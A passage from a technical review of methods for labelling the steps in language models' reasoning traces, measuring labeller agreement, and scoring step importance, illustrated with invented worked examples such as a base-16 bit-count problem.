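- It occurs in traces from at least three benchmarks.
- All three of its words are among the 2,000 most common in the collection.

The filters remove phrases tied to a subject, such as "the double bond" in chemistry, and leave 5,464 openings. Each sentence that starts with one of these openings begins a new step, which Lee and colleagues call a span. The span continues until the next such sentence.

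A small language model first turns each opening into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. K-means, a standard grouping procedure, then places K centres among these lists, assigns each opening to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its openings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This produced seven groups, which Lee and colleagues call operators.

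| Operator | Typical openings | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" | starts a new operation |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but let me" | adds a caveat or complication |
| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" | refers to facts or given information |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" | draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" | considers a tentative possibility |
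| Backtracking | "wait no", "wait let me" | signals a possible error |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | states a necessary condition |

The program finds the operators in the whole collection in less than five minutes, and labelling a new trace then only requires looking up each opening in a list. The same opening always gets the same label, but a minor word can change the label. "Let me check" is labelled as initiating, "but let me check" as qualifying and "wait, let me check" as backtracking, although all three introduce a check.

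A labelled trace in the paper shows how this can go wrong. The model is looking for the integer roots of an equation, and two of its sentences begin with "Therefore". Most readers would call both inferences, but the one that lists the possible roots is labelled "hypothesizing" and the one that gives the final answer is labelled "qualifying".

### Why seven operators?

Lee and colleagues tried six to eleven groups and chose the number that gave the best agreement between the program and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on held-out spans. Kappa was 0.693 for seven groups, 0.648 for nine, and between 0.558 and 0.611 for the others. If each figure is based on about 350 spans, as in their later test, its standard error is about 0.03, so the difference between seven and nine groups could be due to chance.

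They then tested the seven operators with three language models as judges. Each judge was given the operators' names, descriptions and 12 most common openings, and labelled 50 spans per operator. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the program on 76.0% of spans, GPT-5.4-Mini on 71.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 69.7%. Guessing would match 14.3%. Sonnet had helped choose the number of groups but agreed least with the program, so there is no sign that its earlier role inflated the figures.

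This test shows that other models can recognise the groups. It is weaker evidence that the labels describe what the steps do, because those models had seen typical openings and could match a span by its first words. In a stricter test, the models would have to infer the role from the rest of the span, with its opening hidden.

To test whether the names were stable, Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 name each group 30 times, with different example spans each time. Descriptions of the same group had a median similarity of 0.660, compared with 0.467 for descriptions of different groups. When they repeated this with random collections of spans, the similarity was still 0.565. A language model will therefore describe even a collection of unrelated steps fairly consistently, so a convincing name is only modest evidence that a group is real.

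Lee and colleagues found all seven operators in every model and on every benchmark, and they take this as a sign that extended reasoning has a common vocabulary. Some of this agreement comes from the filters, which exclude any opening found on only one or two benchmarks.

### Most backtracking is local

ReasonOps labels a step as backtracking based on how it begins, so the label doesn't show how much of the earlier reasoning the model reconsiders. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 of these steps in traces on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and judge how much the model reconsidered in each.

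| What the model did | Share of backtracking events |
|---|---|
| Rechecked one calculation, fact or claim | 85.4% |
| Reopened one case or part of the problem | 12.8% |
| Abandoned its strategy for another | 1.6% |

In Venhoff and colleagues' earlier list, backtracking requires the model to abandon its current approach, so very few of these events would qualify.

Some changes of approach begin with "Alternatively", which ReasonOps usually labels as hypothesizing. But only 1.6% of 192 hypothesizing events involved abandoning the strategy, so checking the wrong label doesn't fully explain the low figure. The figure comes from one judge and one benchmark, and results may differ for mathematics problems, which often allow several methods.

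### Operators and correct answers

Lee and colleagues grouped initiating, inferring, constraining and grounding as committal operators, and qualifying, backtracking and hypothesizing as reflective ones. For each trace, they subtracted the share of reflective operators from the share of committal ones. They classed a problem as easy if more than two thirds of the models solved it, and as hard if fewer than a third did.

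| Problems | Difference in correct traces | Difference in incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 44.2 points | 7.5 points |
| Hard | 30.4 points | 34.9 points |

On easy problems, a randomly chosen correct trace had a larger difference than a randomly chosen incorrect one 76% of the time. On hard problems, this happened 48% of the time, no better than guessing. However, incorrect traces on hard problems used more inferring relative to hypothesizing, and this contrast grew towards the end of the trace.

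Lee and colleagues conclude that reflection improves performance on hard problems and harms it on easy ones. Their comparison doesn't establish either effect. When a model has difficulty with an easy problem, that difficulty may lead to both more reflection and more errors, without the reflection causing the errors. Testing the causal claim would require changing the amount of reflection and measuring the effect on accuracy.

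They also trained a small model to rank attempts at the same problem using only the sequence of operators. It ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 70% of the time, compared with at most 55% for trace length and 60% for a count of spans that begin with "wait". With only half of each trace, it was right 66% of the time.

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes differences in difficulty, but the attempts came from all 12 models, which vary in strength. Operators also partly reflect style. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on operator patterns and the wording of the openings, and it identified which model had written a trace 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The ranking model may therefore have partly learned to recognise the stronger models. Ranking several attempts by the same model at the same problem would show how much of the signal remains.

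### Do these methods avoid prior assumptions?

The earlier version of Venhoff and colleagues' paper describes their method as unbiased and free of manual or LLM-derived assumptions, and Lee and colleagues say theirs needs no predefined vocabulary. Both methods remove one important choice, since nobody decides beforehand that there must be a group for planning or for checking, but several other choices remain.

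Both methods define what counts as a step before they look for groups. Venhoff and colleagues split traces at punctuation, so no category can describe a check that runs over ten sentences. ReasonOps uses the same openings to set the boundaries and the labels, so a change of direction with a rare opening gets neither a boundary nor a label of its own. Researchers also chose which numbers of groups to try, which benchmarks to use, and, for the autoencoder, how many categories can be active in one sentence.

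Language models then bring in assumptions of their own. In ReasonOps, a judge's opinion determined the number of groups. In the method that uses activations, one model writes the descriptions and another uses them to score the categories. The prompt for o4-mini has an optional place for five example categories. Whether or not Venhoff and colleagues filled it, their published descriptions repeatedly exclude planning, uncertainty, assumptions, definitions and hypotheses, even for categories that contain only arithmetic. This list was probably in o4-mini's prompt, in which case the prompt introduced some familiar hand-made distinctions.

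Researchers can also introduce roles after the grouping. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on activations at the ends of steps. To interpret the features, they had GPT-5 label each step with one of three roles they had chosen (reflection, backtracking or other), then looked for the features most active in each group. The features for reflection and backtracking overlapped considerably, which gives some support to taxonomies that combine the two.

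### Wording and activations

A model's activations contain information about the words it is processing, so they can reflect how a step sounds as well as what it does, which makes them less different from step openings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoder features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features could be activated by inserting a few of the words that most strongly activated each one into text without any reasoning. For the rest, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed all the tests.

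These features came from large autoencoders trained on single tokens, so the result may not hold for a small autoencoder trained on whole sentences. Ma and colleagues' paraphrase test would be easy to adapt. An analyst could replace "Wait, that disagrees with 20" with "This result conflicts with the earlier 20" and see whether the category changes.

The next table applies both methods to the invented base-16 example. The labels in the middle column are based on the descriptions of the five categories for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, since only the autoencoder could assign the actual categories. The last column assumes that openings such as "wait that disagrees" are too rare to pass the filters.

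| Sentence | Closest activation category | ReasonOps |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so five digits give 20 bits. | recall of domain knowledge or numeric computation | no frequent opening |
| (2) But let me check by converting to decimal. | metacognitive markers | qualifying |
| (3) 66666 in base 16 is 419,430. | numeric computation | same span |
| (4) That lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so 19 bits. | numeric computation | same span |
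| (5) Wait, that disagrees with 20. | metacognitive markers | same span |
| (6) The leading 6 is 110, which needs three bits. | recall of domain knowledge or numeric computation | same span |
| (7) The answer is 19. | none fits well | new span, probably inferring |

The activation categories separate the calculations from the remarks around them, but give the same label to the decision to check and the discovery of a contradiction. ReasonOps groups the decision, the conversion, the contradiction and the explanation into one qualifying step. If that step raised the probability of the answer 19, an analyst would attribute the increase to a caveat, even though most of the step is calculation.

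## How are labels assigned, and how well do labellers agree?

People have labelled the steps in a few small collections of traces, but most studies use a program or a language model because there are too many steps to label by hand. A step's label depends partly on how much of the trace the labeller can see and on the rules for steps that could fit more than one label. People often disagree even when they use the same definitions.

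### Keyword matching

The simplest method is to search each step for certain words. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* on about 500,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. They suspected that traces that keep switching to new ideas make poor training examples. Labelling every step with a language model would have taken over 100 million judgements, because there were more than 200 steps per trace, so they calculated the share of steps in each trace that contained words such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half of the traces with the lowest shares gave an average accuracy of 59.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for the half with the highest shares.

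Keywords are therefore good enough to sort whole traces, but they are less reliable for single steps. Li, Xi and colleagues print a trace in which two steps contain the words "so perhaps only one". A language model labelled one step as checking and the other as proposing an idea, but a keyword search would treat them alike. The search would also miss "Let's think geometrically", which starts a new approach without any of the listed words. The language model also missed the new approach and labelled the step as ordinary deduction.

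### Language models as judges

Bogdan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problem and the whole trace, with its sentences numbered, in one prompt. GPT-4o could give a sentence several labels, and a ninth label, "unknown", was available for sentences that fit none of the eight functions.

One of the prompt's examples conflicts with its definitions. The instructions describe a sentence 24 that "plugs in a final answer to verify correctness", which fits the definition of self checking, but the sample output labels it as uncertainty management. Language models tend to follow examples closely, so this may be one reason GPT-4o used the self-checking label only once in the printed part of the base-16 trace.

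Li, Xi and colleagues gave their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, much less context. It received only two consecutive steps and chose one of four labels for the second:

- Propose: suggest a new idea, hypothesis or alternative path.
- Deduce: calculate or draw a direct inference from what came just before.
- Verify: pause to check a result or the current approach.
- Backtrack: recognise an error or dead end and abandon the current path.

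They labelled 37,294 steps this way, from 100 DeepSeek-R1 traces and 100 gpt-oss-120b traces on the same problems. While refining the prompt, they found that even strong judges sometimes gave a step the label that belonged to the previous one, so they added a rule to consider only the action in the current step.

In ThinkARM, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a guidebook, the earlier text and the labels it had already assigned, and had it justify each new label. Including the earlier labels probably makes the labelling more consistent, but it also lets one mistake influence later labels.

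### How context and rules change a label

Sentence 4 of the invented base-16 example, "That lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so 19 bits", is both a calculation and part of a check. A judge given the whole trace can use sentence 2, which announces the check, and sentence 5, which compares the result with the earlier answer. If it can give several labels, it could choose both active computation and self checking. A judge given only sentences 3 and 4, which are both calculations, will almost certainly choose Deduce.

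Labelling rules can affect the label even when the labeller has enough context. For sentence 3, the two-step judge also receives sentence 2, "But let me check by converting to decimal", so it can recognise a check. But the rule to label only the current action still points to Deduce. Li and colleagues' paragraph guidebook for Schoenfeld's episodes has nearly the opposite rule, which is to label the whole of a check as Verify. Two labellers could therefore follow their instructions perfectly and report very different amounts of checking.

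Li, Xi and colleagues also have a rule for choosing between Propose and Deduce, the "Pivot vs. Progress" test. A step is Deduce if it works out the consequences of the previous step and Propose if it turns to a new angle. The prompt lists "Perhaps", "Alternatively" and "What if" as signs of a new angle. Listing these words makes labels more consistent in close cases but ties them to wording. The judge's labels and the keyword counts therefore partly measure the same thing, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

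Giving a model a guidebook of written rules can make its labels match human labels much more often. In Li and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to SAT questions, GPT-4.1 matched the human labels for 44.4% of paragraphs without the guidebook and 74.0% with it. For sentences, agreement rose from 59.5% to 67.6%. Giving GPT-4.1 labelled examples instead of the guidebook helped less, raising agreement to 55.9% for paragraphs and 60.4% for sentences.

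### Small classifiers that label steps as they appear

A judge is too slow to label steps while a model is writing. In tests by Belkhiter and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini took about 0.85 seconds per step, or more than six minutes for an average AIME trace. They and others have therefore used a judge's labels to train BERT, a much smaller language model, to label steps quickly.

The labels came from ReasonType, a set of 13 step types. To build it, Belkhiter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 6,897 steps in its own words, which produced 162 different labels for one model's steps and 179 for another's. They then merged these labels by hand.

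In *Step-Tagging*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each type of step. Each classifier predicts whether a new step has its label, and a program stops the trace when the number of steps of a chosen type, such as verification, passes a limit. The classifiers agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 89% to 97% of steps. This agreement is less impressive for rare labels, because a classifier that never found context repetition, which made up only 1.7% of steps, would be right 98.3% of the time.

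Macro-F1 exposes this problem. It calculates F1 separately for steps with and without the label and averages the two, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The real classifier scored 0.65, compared with about 0.50 for one that never finds context repetition.

In *TRACES*, Belkhiter and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with one that has three classes. Constructive steps restate the problem or recall definitions, evaluative steps verify or state a final conclusion, and all remaining types form the third class. After each step, the program calculates

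R = C/(C + E)

where C and E are the numbers of constructive and evaluative steps so far. With 12 constructive and 8 evaluative steps, R is 0.6. When R stays at or below a chosen threshold for five steps in a row, the program stops the trace and prompts the model for its answer. This saved 20% to 50% of tokens on standard benchmarks with little loss of accuracy, although the main experiments applied the rule to traces that were already complete.

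The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.76 to 0.88 on models and datasets outside its training data. These scores measure how well it reproduces GPT-4o-mini's labels, which Belkhiter and colleagues acknowledge they did not compare with human ones. For example, if GPT-4o-mini matched human labels on 80% of steps and the classifier matched GPT-4o-mini on 90%, the classifier could match human labels on anywhere from 70% to 90%.

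### Probes on activations

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations instead of its text. Bogdan and colleagues averaged the activations in the last layer of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B over each sentence and trained a probe to predict GPT-4o's label. The probe had a macro-F1 of 0.71 on traces from outside its training data. It identified 79% of uncertainty management sentences and 74% of active computation sentences, but only about 60% of plan generation sentences.

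They cite the probe in support of their categories, and it shows that the labels follow patterns in the activations. But the probe learned from GPT-4o's labels, including any consistent mistakes, which only a comparison with human labels could reveal.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of steps that two labellers give the same label. It can be high just because one label is common. Suppose two labellers label 100 steps as follows.

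| | Second person: computation | Second person: planning |
|---|---|---|
| First person: computation | 84 | 6 |
| First person: planning | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 steps, but on only four of the ten that the first person calls planning. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, 0.88, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Both people label 90% of steps as computation and 10% as planning, so pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33. If both labels were equally common, 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

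Raw agreement and kappa can differ greatly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), two experts agreed on 92.1% of 542 annotations, but kappa was −0.014, slightly below chance level. Nearly all the annotations were in the category "correct", so despite the high raw agreement, there were too few others to show whether the experts could identify the same errors. When one category dominates like this, a low kappa doesn't mean that most of the labels are wrong.

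### Reported agreement on step labels

Three people and GPT-5.6-sol labelled the same steps for *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how AI agents work on problems with checkable answers. *MR-Align* (2025), on making reasoning models more factual, had two people give each step one or two of 15 labels. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared one person's labels with those of GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows their figures beside those from the studies above.

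| Study | Who is compared | Labels and sample | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaDiana* | person and person | 6 labels, 60 steps | 63.2% | 0.47 |
| *MR-Align* | person and person | 15 labels, 775 steps | 51.3% | 0.51 |
| *AlphaDiana* | GPT-5.6-sol and each person | 6 labels, 60 steps | 76.0% | 0.64 |
| *AlphaDiana* | GPT-5.6-sol and the human majority | 6 labels, 55 steps | 90.9% | 0.87 |
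| Li and colleagues (ThinkARM) | GPT-5 and human labels | 8 labels, 7,067 sentences | 86.3% | 0.83 |
| Li and colleagues (SAT questions) | GPT-4.1 and human labels | 7 labels, about 930 sentences | 80.5% | 0.76 |
| Li, Xi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 and human labels | 4 labels, 200 steps | 92.5% | – |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | GPT-OSS-120B and one person | planning or not, 56 steps | – | 0.22 |
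| Belkhiter and colleagues (*TRACES*) | five runs of GPT-4o-mini | 13 labels, 1,000 steps | – | 0.78 |
| Belkhiter and colleagues (*TRACES*) | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 13 labels, 1,000 steps | – | 0.60 |
| Belkhiter and colleagues (*TRACES*) | other pairs of judges | 13 labels, 1,000 steps | – | 0.38 to 0.46 |

The figure for repeated runs is Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. The taxonomies, texts and labellers all differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking.

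Some of the disagreement between people comes from steps with two roles. The *MR-Align* figures count only identical sets of labels as agreement. If one person's labels only have to include the other's, agreement rises to 83.4% and kappa to 0.83, so many of the disagreements were about whether to add a second label. In a study that allows only one label per step, some of these disagreements would become cases where two people choose different labels.

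The figures for GPT-4.1 need some caution. With the same guidebook and examples, it matched 68.1% of sentence labels across the whole SAT collection, but 80.5% in the 30% of it that Li and colleagues set aside for testing. If both figures are right, it matched about 63% of the labels for the remaining sentences. Such a large gap suggests that the two tests differed in something besides the sentences they covered.

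Li, Xi and colleagues report 92.5% agreement between the judge and people, which looks strong for their main comparison, between Propose and Deduce. If people used the labels in the same proportions as the judge, kappa would be a little over 0.8. But the judge assigned Verify and Backtrack to fewer than 5% of steps, so a random sample of 200 would contain roughly six to nine such steps, far too few to show whether the judge can recognise checking or backtracking.

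The lowest agreement, a kappa of 0.22, comes from agents' steps. The person found planning in 11 of the 56 steps and GPT-OSS-120B found it in 22. The kappa implies that both found planning in only seven steps. One person's labels for 56 steps are weak evidence about agents in general, but good results on mathematics may not carry over to agents' steps.

### Why judges can agree with each other more than with people

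Two model judges can agree with each other because they share a bias. Suppose people label 20 announcements, such as "let me check", half as plans and half as checks. If both judges label all 20 as checks, they agree with each other on every one but with the human labels on only ten. Models trained on similar text and given the same prompt may well share such biases.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) labelled statements in persuasive arguments. Two models reached a kappa of 0.75 on the type of statement, while two people reached only 0.45 on a sample of 100. Agreement between judges is not always high, as the *TRACES* figures show, and high agreement mainly shows that another judge would give similar results.

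A judge can also agree with people more than people agree with each other, as in *AlphaDiana*. Suppose there are two labels, and each person chooses the intended one 80% of the time and the judge 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people will then agree on 68% of steps, and the judge will agree with each person on 77%.

Agreement with the majority is higher still because voting removes many individual mistakes. It also removes hard cases, and *AlphaDiana* left out five of the 60 steps because they had no majority label. People labelled these 60 steps without seeing the model's labels. In another phase they could see the model's labels, but their average agreement with it was only 67.2%, so there is no sign that they copied its answers.

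### What labelling errors do to a result

Suppose a trace has 100 planning steps with a mean importance of 0.40 and 100 computation steps with a mean of 0.10. A judge swaps the labels of 20 randomly chosen steps from each group. The measured means are then:

- planning: 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34
- computation: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16

The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18. In general,

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

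where a is the share of steps labelled planning that are really computation, and b is the share of steps labelled computation that are really planning. Random errors like these make a real difference look smaller, but they can't create one on average. They reverse it only if a + b is more than 1.

Labelling errors affect the rarer category more. In Bogdan and colleagues' traces, active computation is about twice as common as plan generation. If a judge mislabelled a fifth of the steps in each of these categories as the other, about 35% of the steps labelled planning would really be computation, and the measured difference between the two categories' averages would be 55% of the true difference.

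Systematic errors are more serious because the mislabelled steps may be unusually important. For example, "Alternatively, 16^5 is 2^20, so at most 20 bits" is a computation step, but a judge that relies on the first word might label it as planning. Suppose 20 of the 100 computation steps start this way and the judge labels them all as planning. These 20 steps have an importance of 0.60, and the other 80 have an importance of 0.10. The table shows the effect for two possible sets of 100 planning steps.

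| Real planning steps | True means: planning, computation | Measured means: planning, computation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at 0.60 and 80 at 0.10 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.27, 0.10 |
| 10 at 0.60 and 90 at 0.10 | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.10 |

The judge labels about 90% of the steps correctly in both rows. In the first row, its errors create a gap where there was none. In the second, computation steps are more important on average, but the judge's errors make planning steps appear more important.

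In the confusion table for GPT-4.1 from Li and colleagues' SAT study, the model's Verify labels are much less reliable than its Plan labels. Of the sentences GPT-4.1 labelled Plan, people gave 84% the same label and 7% the label Implement, so random confusion between those two categories would have little effect. GPT-4.1 labelled 28.4% of sentences Verify, compared with 20.3% for people, and people agreed with only 65% of its Verify labels. People had labelled most of the extra sentences Analyze or Implement, perhaps because they were calculations within a check. An average importance for Verify based on GPT-4.1's labels would therefore partly measure the importance of ordinary calculation and inference.

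If errors are random, an analyst can estimate a and b from a hand-labelled sample and divide the measured gap by 1 − a − b. In the first example, 0.18/0.6 gives the true gap of 0.30. This correction fails when errors depend on importance. To check for this, people could relabel the highest-scoring steps in each category and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the scores or the judge's labels. If the judge makes more mistakes among the highest-scoring steps, the difference between categories may come from the labelling.

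## How does the size of a step change its measured importance?

Even when every label is right, a step's importance score depends on where the step begins and ends. If an analyst joins two sentences into one step, the new score may be equal to, well below or well above the sum of the old ones, depending on the measure. Step size also affects how much of a score is sampling noise and how easily a restatement elsewhere in the trace can hide a step's effect.

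### Five measures of importance

All five measures compare what the model does with a step and without it. The simplest is the advantage, the change in value across the step:

Aᵢ = Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁

Vᵢ is the value at the end of step i, and V₀ is the value when the model starts from the prompt alone. A positive advantage means the step made the answer more likely. Du and colleagues borrow the term "advantage" from reinforcement learning, where it means how much better an action is than what the model would have done on average.

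Resampling importance, which Bogdan and colleagues define, compares all the answers instead of one:

Rᵢ = D(pᵢ₋₁ ‖ pᵢ), where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

Here pᵢ is the distribution of final answers among rollouts that start at the end of step i, and the sum runs over all answers a. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

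Rollouts that start just before a step often begin by writing the same step again in slightly different words, so they show little about what happens without it. Counterfactual importance leaves them out:

Cᵢ = D(p*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ pᵢ)

The distribution p*ᵢ₋₁ includes only rollouts whose first new step differs in meaning from step i.

Forced-answer importance uses no further reasoning at all. The analyst interrupts the model after each step, adds the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and samples an answer, 100 times in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment. If fᵢ is the distribution of these immediate answers, then

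Fᵢ = D(fᵢ₋₁ ‖ fᵢ)

This takes less compute than full rollouts, but it misses steps that matter because of the work they lead to. For example, in the real base-16 trace, it did not show that the proposal to convert to decimal was important.

The last measure removes one step at a time and leaves the rest of the trace unchanged. For a later step t,

L(i, t) = ℓ(t with step i present) − ℓ(t with step i removed)

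where ℓ is the log probability that the model gives to the existing text of step t. The later text can also be the final answer.

Removal and advantage can give different results for the same step. Sentence 3 of the invented base-16 example converts 66666 to 419,430. Once the model has decided to convert, it will almost always do so correctly, so writing the sentence hardly changes the value. But removing it makes the text of sentence 4, which compares 419,430 with powers of two, much less likely. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical expression that a strong model can always evaluate, so that no intermediate result has any advantage even though each is necessary.

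### Advantages add up

Suppose the seven sentences of the example have the following values for the answer 19. These are a fresh set of invented numbers.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after the sentence | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Advantage | | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.02 | +0.15 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Sentence 1 contains the wrong answer of 20 bits and lowers the value. Sentence 2, the decision to check by converting to decimal, more than repairs the damage. If one step contains both sentences, its advantage is

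V₂ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) = −0.30 + 0.60 = +0.30

When two sentences are merged into one step, the value between them cancels out. The same is true for any number of sentences, so the advantage of a merged step is the sum of the advantages of its parts.

| Division | Advantages | Steps that change the value by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence | −0.30, +0.60, +0.02, +0.15, 0.00, +0.02, +0.01 | 3 of 7 |
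| Blank lines | 1–2: +0.30; 3–4: +0.17; 5–7: +0.03 | 2 of 3 |
| Before "But" and "Wait" | 1: −0.30; 2–4: +0.77; 5–7: +0.03 | 2 of 3 |
| Before "Wait" only | 1–4: +0.47; 5–7: +0.03 | 1 of 2 |

Every row adds up to +0.50, the total change from the prompt to the end. With blank-line steps, every paragraph raises the value, so an analyst would not see that the model first made a mistake. Cutting before "But" and "Wait" does keep the mistake separate, but only because a boundary happens to fall where the value starts to rise.

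The last column uses the threshold that Du and colleagues chose for calling a step consequential. The share of steps above it rises from 43% with sentences to 67% with paragraphs. Small changes in the same direction can also add up to a change above the threshold. For example, three sentences that each add 0.08 fall below it, while a paragraph containing them scores +0.24.

Merging sentences can also transfer credit from one function label to another. Cutting before "But" and "Wait" produces a three-sentence step with an importance of +0.77. Its opening sentence, a plan to check, contributes 0.60, and the two calculations that follow contribute only 0.17 together. A labeller who goes by the majority of sentences will call the whole step active computation, which would raise the average for computation from about 0.09, when the calculations are separate steps, to 0.77. Labelling the step by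 its opening sentence would credit the plan with all 0.77. That error is smaller here, but it would be larger if a routine plan introduced a decisive calculation.

### KL divergences do not add up

Suppose every rollout in the example ends in either 19 or 20. The same values then give these scores:

| Step | Advantage | Resampling importance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | −0.30 | 0.22 |
| Sentence 2 | +0.60 | 0.83 |
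| Sentence 3 | +0.02 | 0.001 |
| Sentence 4 | +0.15 | 0.18 |
| Sentences 1–2 as one step | +0.30 | 0.22 |
| Sentences 2–4 as one step | +0.77 | 2.31 |

For sentence 2, for example, the calculation is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83.

Joining sentences 1 and 2 produces a step with about a fifth of their combined score, while joining sentences 2 to 4 produces a step with more than twice the sum of their separate scores. KL divergence can therefore make larger steps look disproportionately important when successive steps move the answers in the same direction.

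Sentence 1 and the first paragraph both have a resampling importance of 0.22, although the sentence makes the answer 19 less likely and the paragraph makes it more likely. Du and colleagues criticise the measure for not showing the direction of the effect. They also object that it rises when probability moves between answers other than the one of interest. If a step changed half of the 20s to 18s, its advantage for 19 would be zero, but its resampling importance would not.

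Sentence 7 raises the value from 0.99 to 1.00, so the answer 20 has a probability of 0.01 before the sentence and zero after it. The formula then divides by zero, and the score is infinite. An analyst can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the score of an unimportant closing sentence will then depend partly on the number chosen.

### Removing steps with AttriCoT

Wei and colleagues call their removal method AttriCoT. It treats the sentences or lines of the prompt and the paragraphs of the trace and final answer as separate units, and works in three stages:

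1. Remove each unit in turn.
2. Run the model once over the shortened text and record the average log probability per token of every later unit.
3. Fit a linear model in which each unit, when present, adds a fixed amount to the log probability of each later unit.

The fitted amounts are the importance scores. In the main version, which removes only single units, the fit is exact and each score is the drop caused by removing that unit. A trace of 144 sentences would need 145 passes plus one for each part of the prompt and the final answer, instead of the roughly 14,400 completions that resampling takes.

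A restatement can hide the effect of deleting a step. Sentence 4 of the example contains the first "19 bits" and sentence 7 repeats the 19, so deleting either one leaves the answer in the trace. Each deletion alone may therefore have little effect on a final "19" after the trace, while deleting both could have a large effect. A merged step containing both copies would then score higher than the sum of its parts' scores, the reverse of the cancellation in the advantage example.

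A solution in *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) probably contains an example of this. Khandoga and colleagues masked parts of solutions to grade-school math problems and measured how far the log probability of the answer fell. In a problem about 36 dishes at a buffet, the calculation 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 gave the final answer but received the lowest score, 102 on their scale. An earlier calculation, a sixth of 36, scored 806. They explain the low score by saying that the last subtraction is mechanical once the earlier numbers are known. But the next line repeats that Oliver can eat 28 dishes, so the model could still get the answer from there when the subtraction was masked. That line scored only 190, perhaps because the subtraction was still visible when the line was masked.

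This problem affects small steps more because a trace is more likely to repeat a sentence than a page. Rollouts have a related weakness. When an analyst removes the decision to convert to decimal and lets the model continue, the model may write "Hmm, let me think" and then decide to convert anyway. That rollout would still count toward counterfactual importance because its first new sentence differs in meaning from the removed one, so the original decision would look less important than it was.

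AttriCoT's linear model assumes that the effect of removing two units is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Wei and colleagues tried a version that also removes random pairs, which could reveal whether this assumption fails, but it helped only slightly. This is weak evidence that restatements do little harm, because a random pair of steps from a long trace will rarely be a statement and its restatement.

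Wei and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked units that came before a given unit, up to a fifth of them, and measuring how quickly that unit's log probability fell. AttriCoT's ranking produced a larger overall fall than Bogdan and colleagues' sentence-masking method in 19 of the 20 combinations of four reasoning models and five question sets. It also did much better than prompting a language model to rank the units. These results suggest that AttriCoT predicts the effects of removal well, but the test favours it because both the ranking and the evaluation are based on drops in log probability after removals.

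The evaluation is also why Wei and colleagues limit each trace to 100 steps. The number of passes needed to score a trace grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the number needed to evaluate the scores grows roughly with the square, so four times as many steps would take about 16 times as many evaluation passes. When they could choose which steps to merge, they kept the amount of text per step as even as possible.

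The average AIME trace in Belkhiter and colleagues' sample had 469 steps. The 100-step limit would merge these into 31 groups of four and 69 groups of five. Removing one group would delete several paragraphs, and could delete a mistake along with its correction. In a short trace, each removal would delete only one paragraph. The scores from the two traces would therefore measure different things, even though both traces have at most 100 steps.

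### Sums and averages over tokens

When researchers measure a step's effect on later text, the length of that later text can also change the score. Suppose that removing a step lowers the log probability of the token "19" in a later step by 2.0 and leaves the other tokens unchanged. The total drop over the later step is 2.0 whatever its length, but the average drop per token is 0.4 if the step has five tokens and 0.1 if it has twenty. Merging later steps can therefore lower an early step's score when the score is an average.

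Wei and colleagues define a step's log probability as a sum over its tokens in their theoretical model, but they average over the tokens when they calculate scores. This stops long later steps from dominating the results. It also gives their merging of steps two opposing effects on the scores. Removing a larger step usually does more damage, but averaging over a larger later step dilutes that damage.

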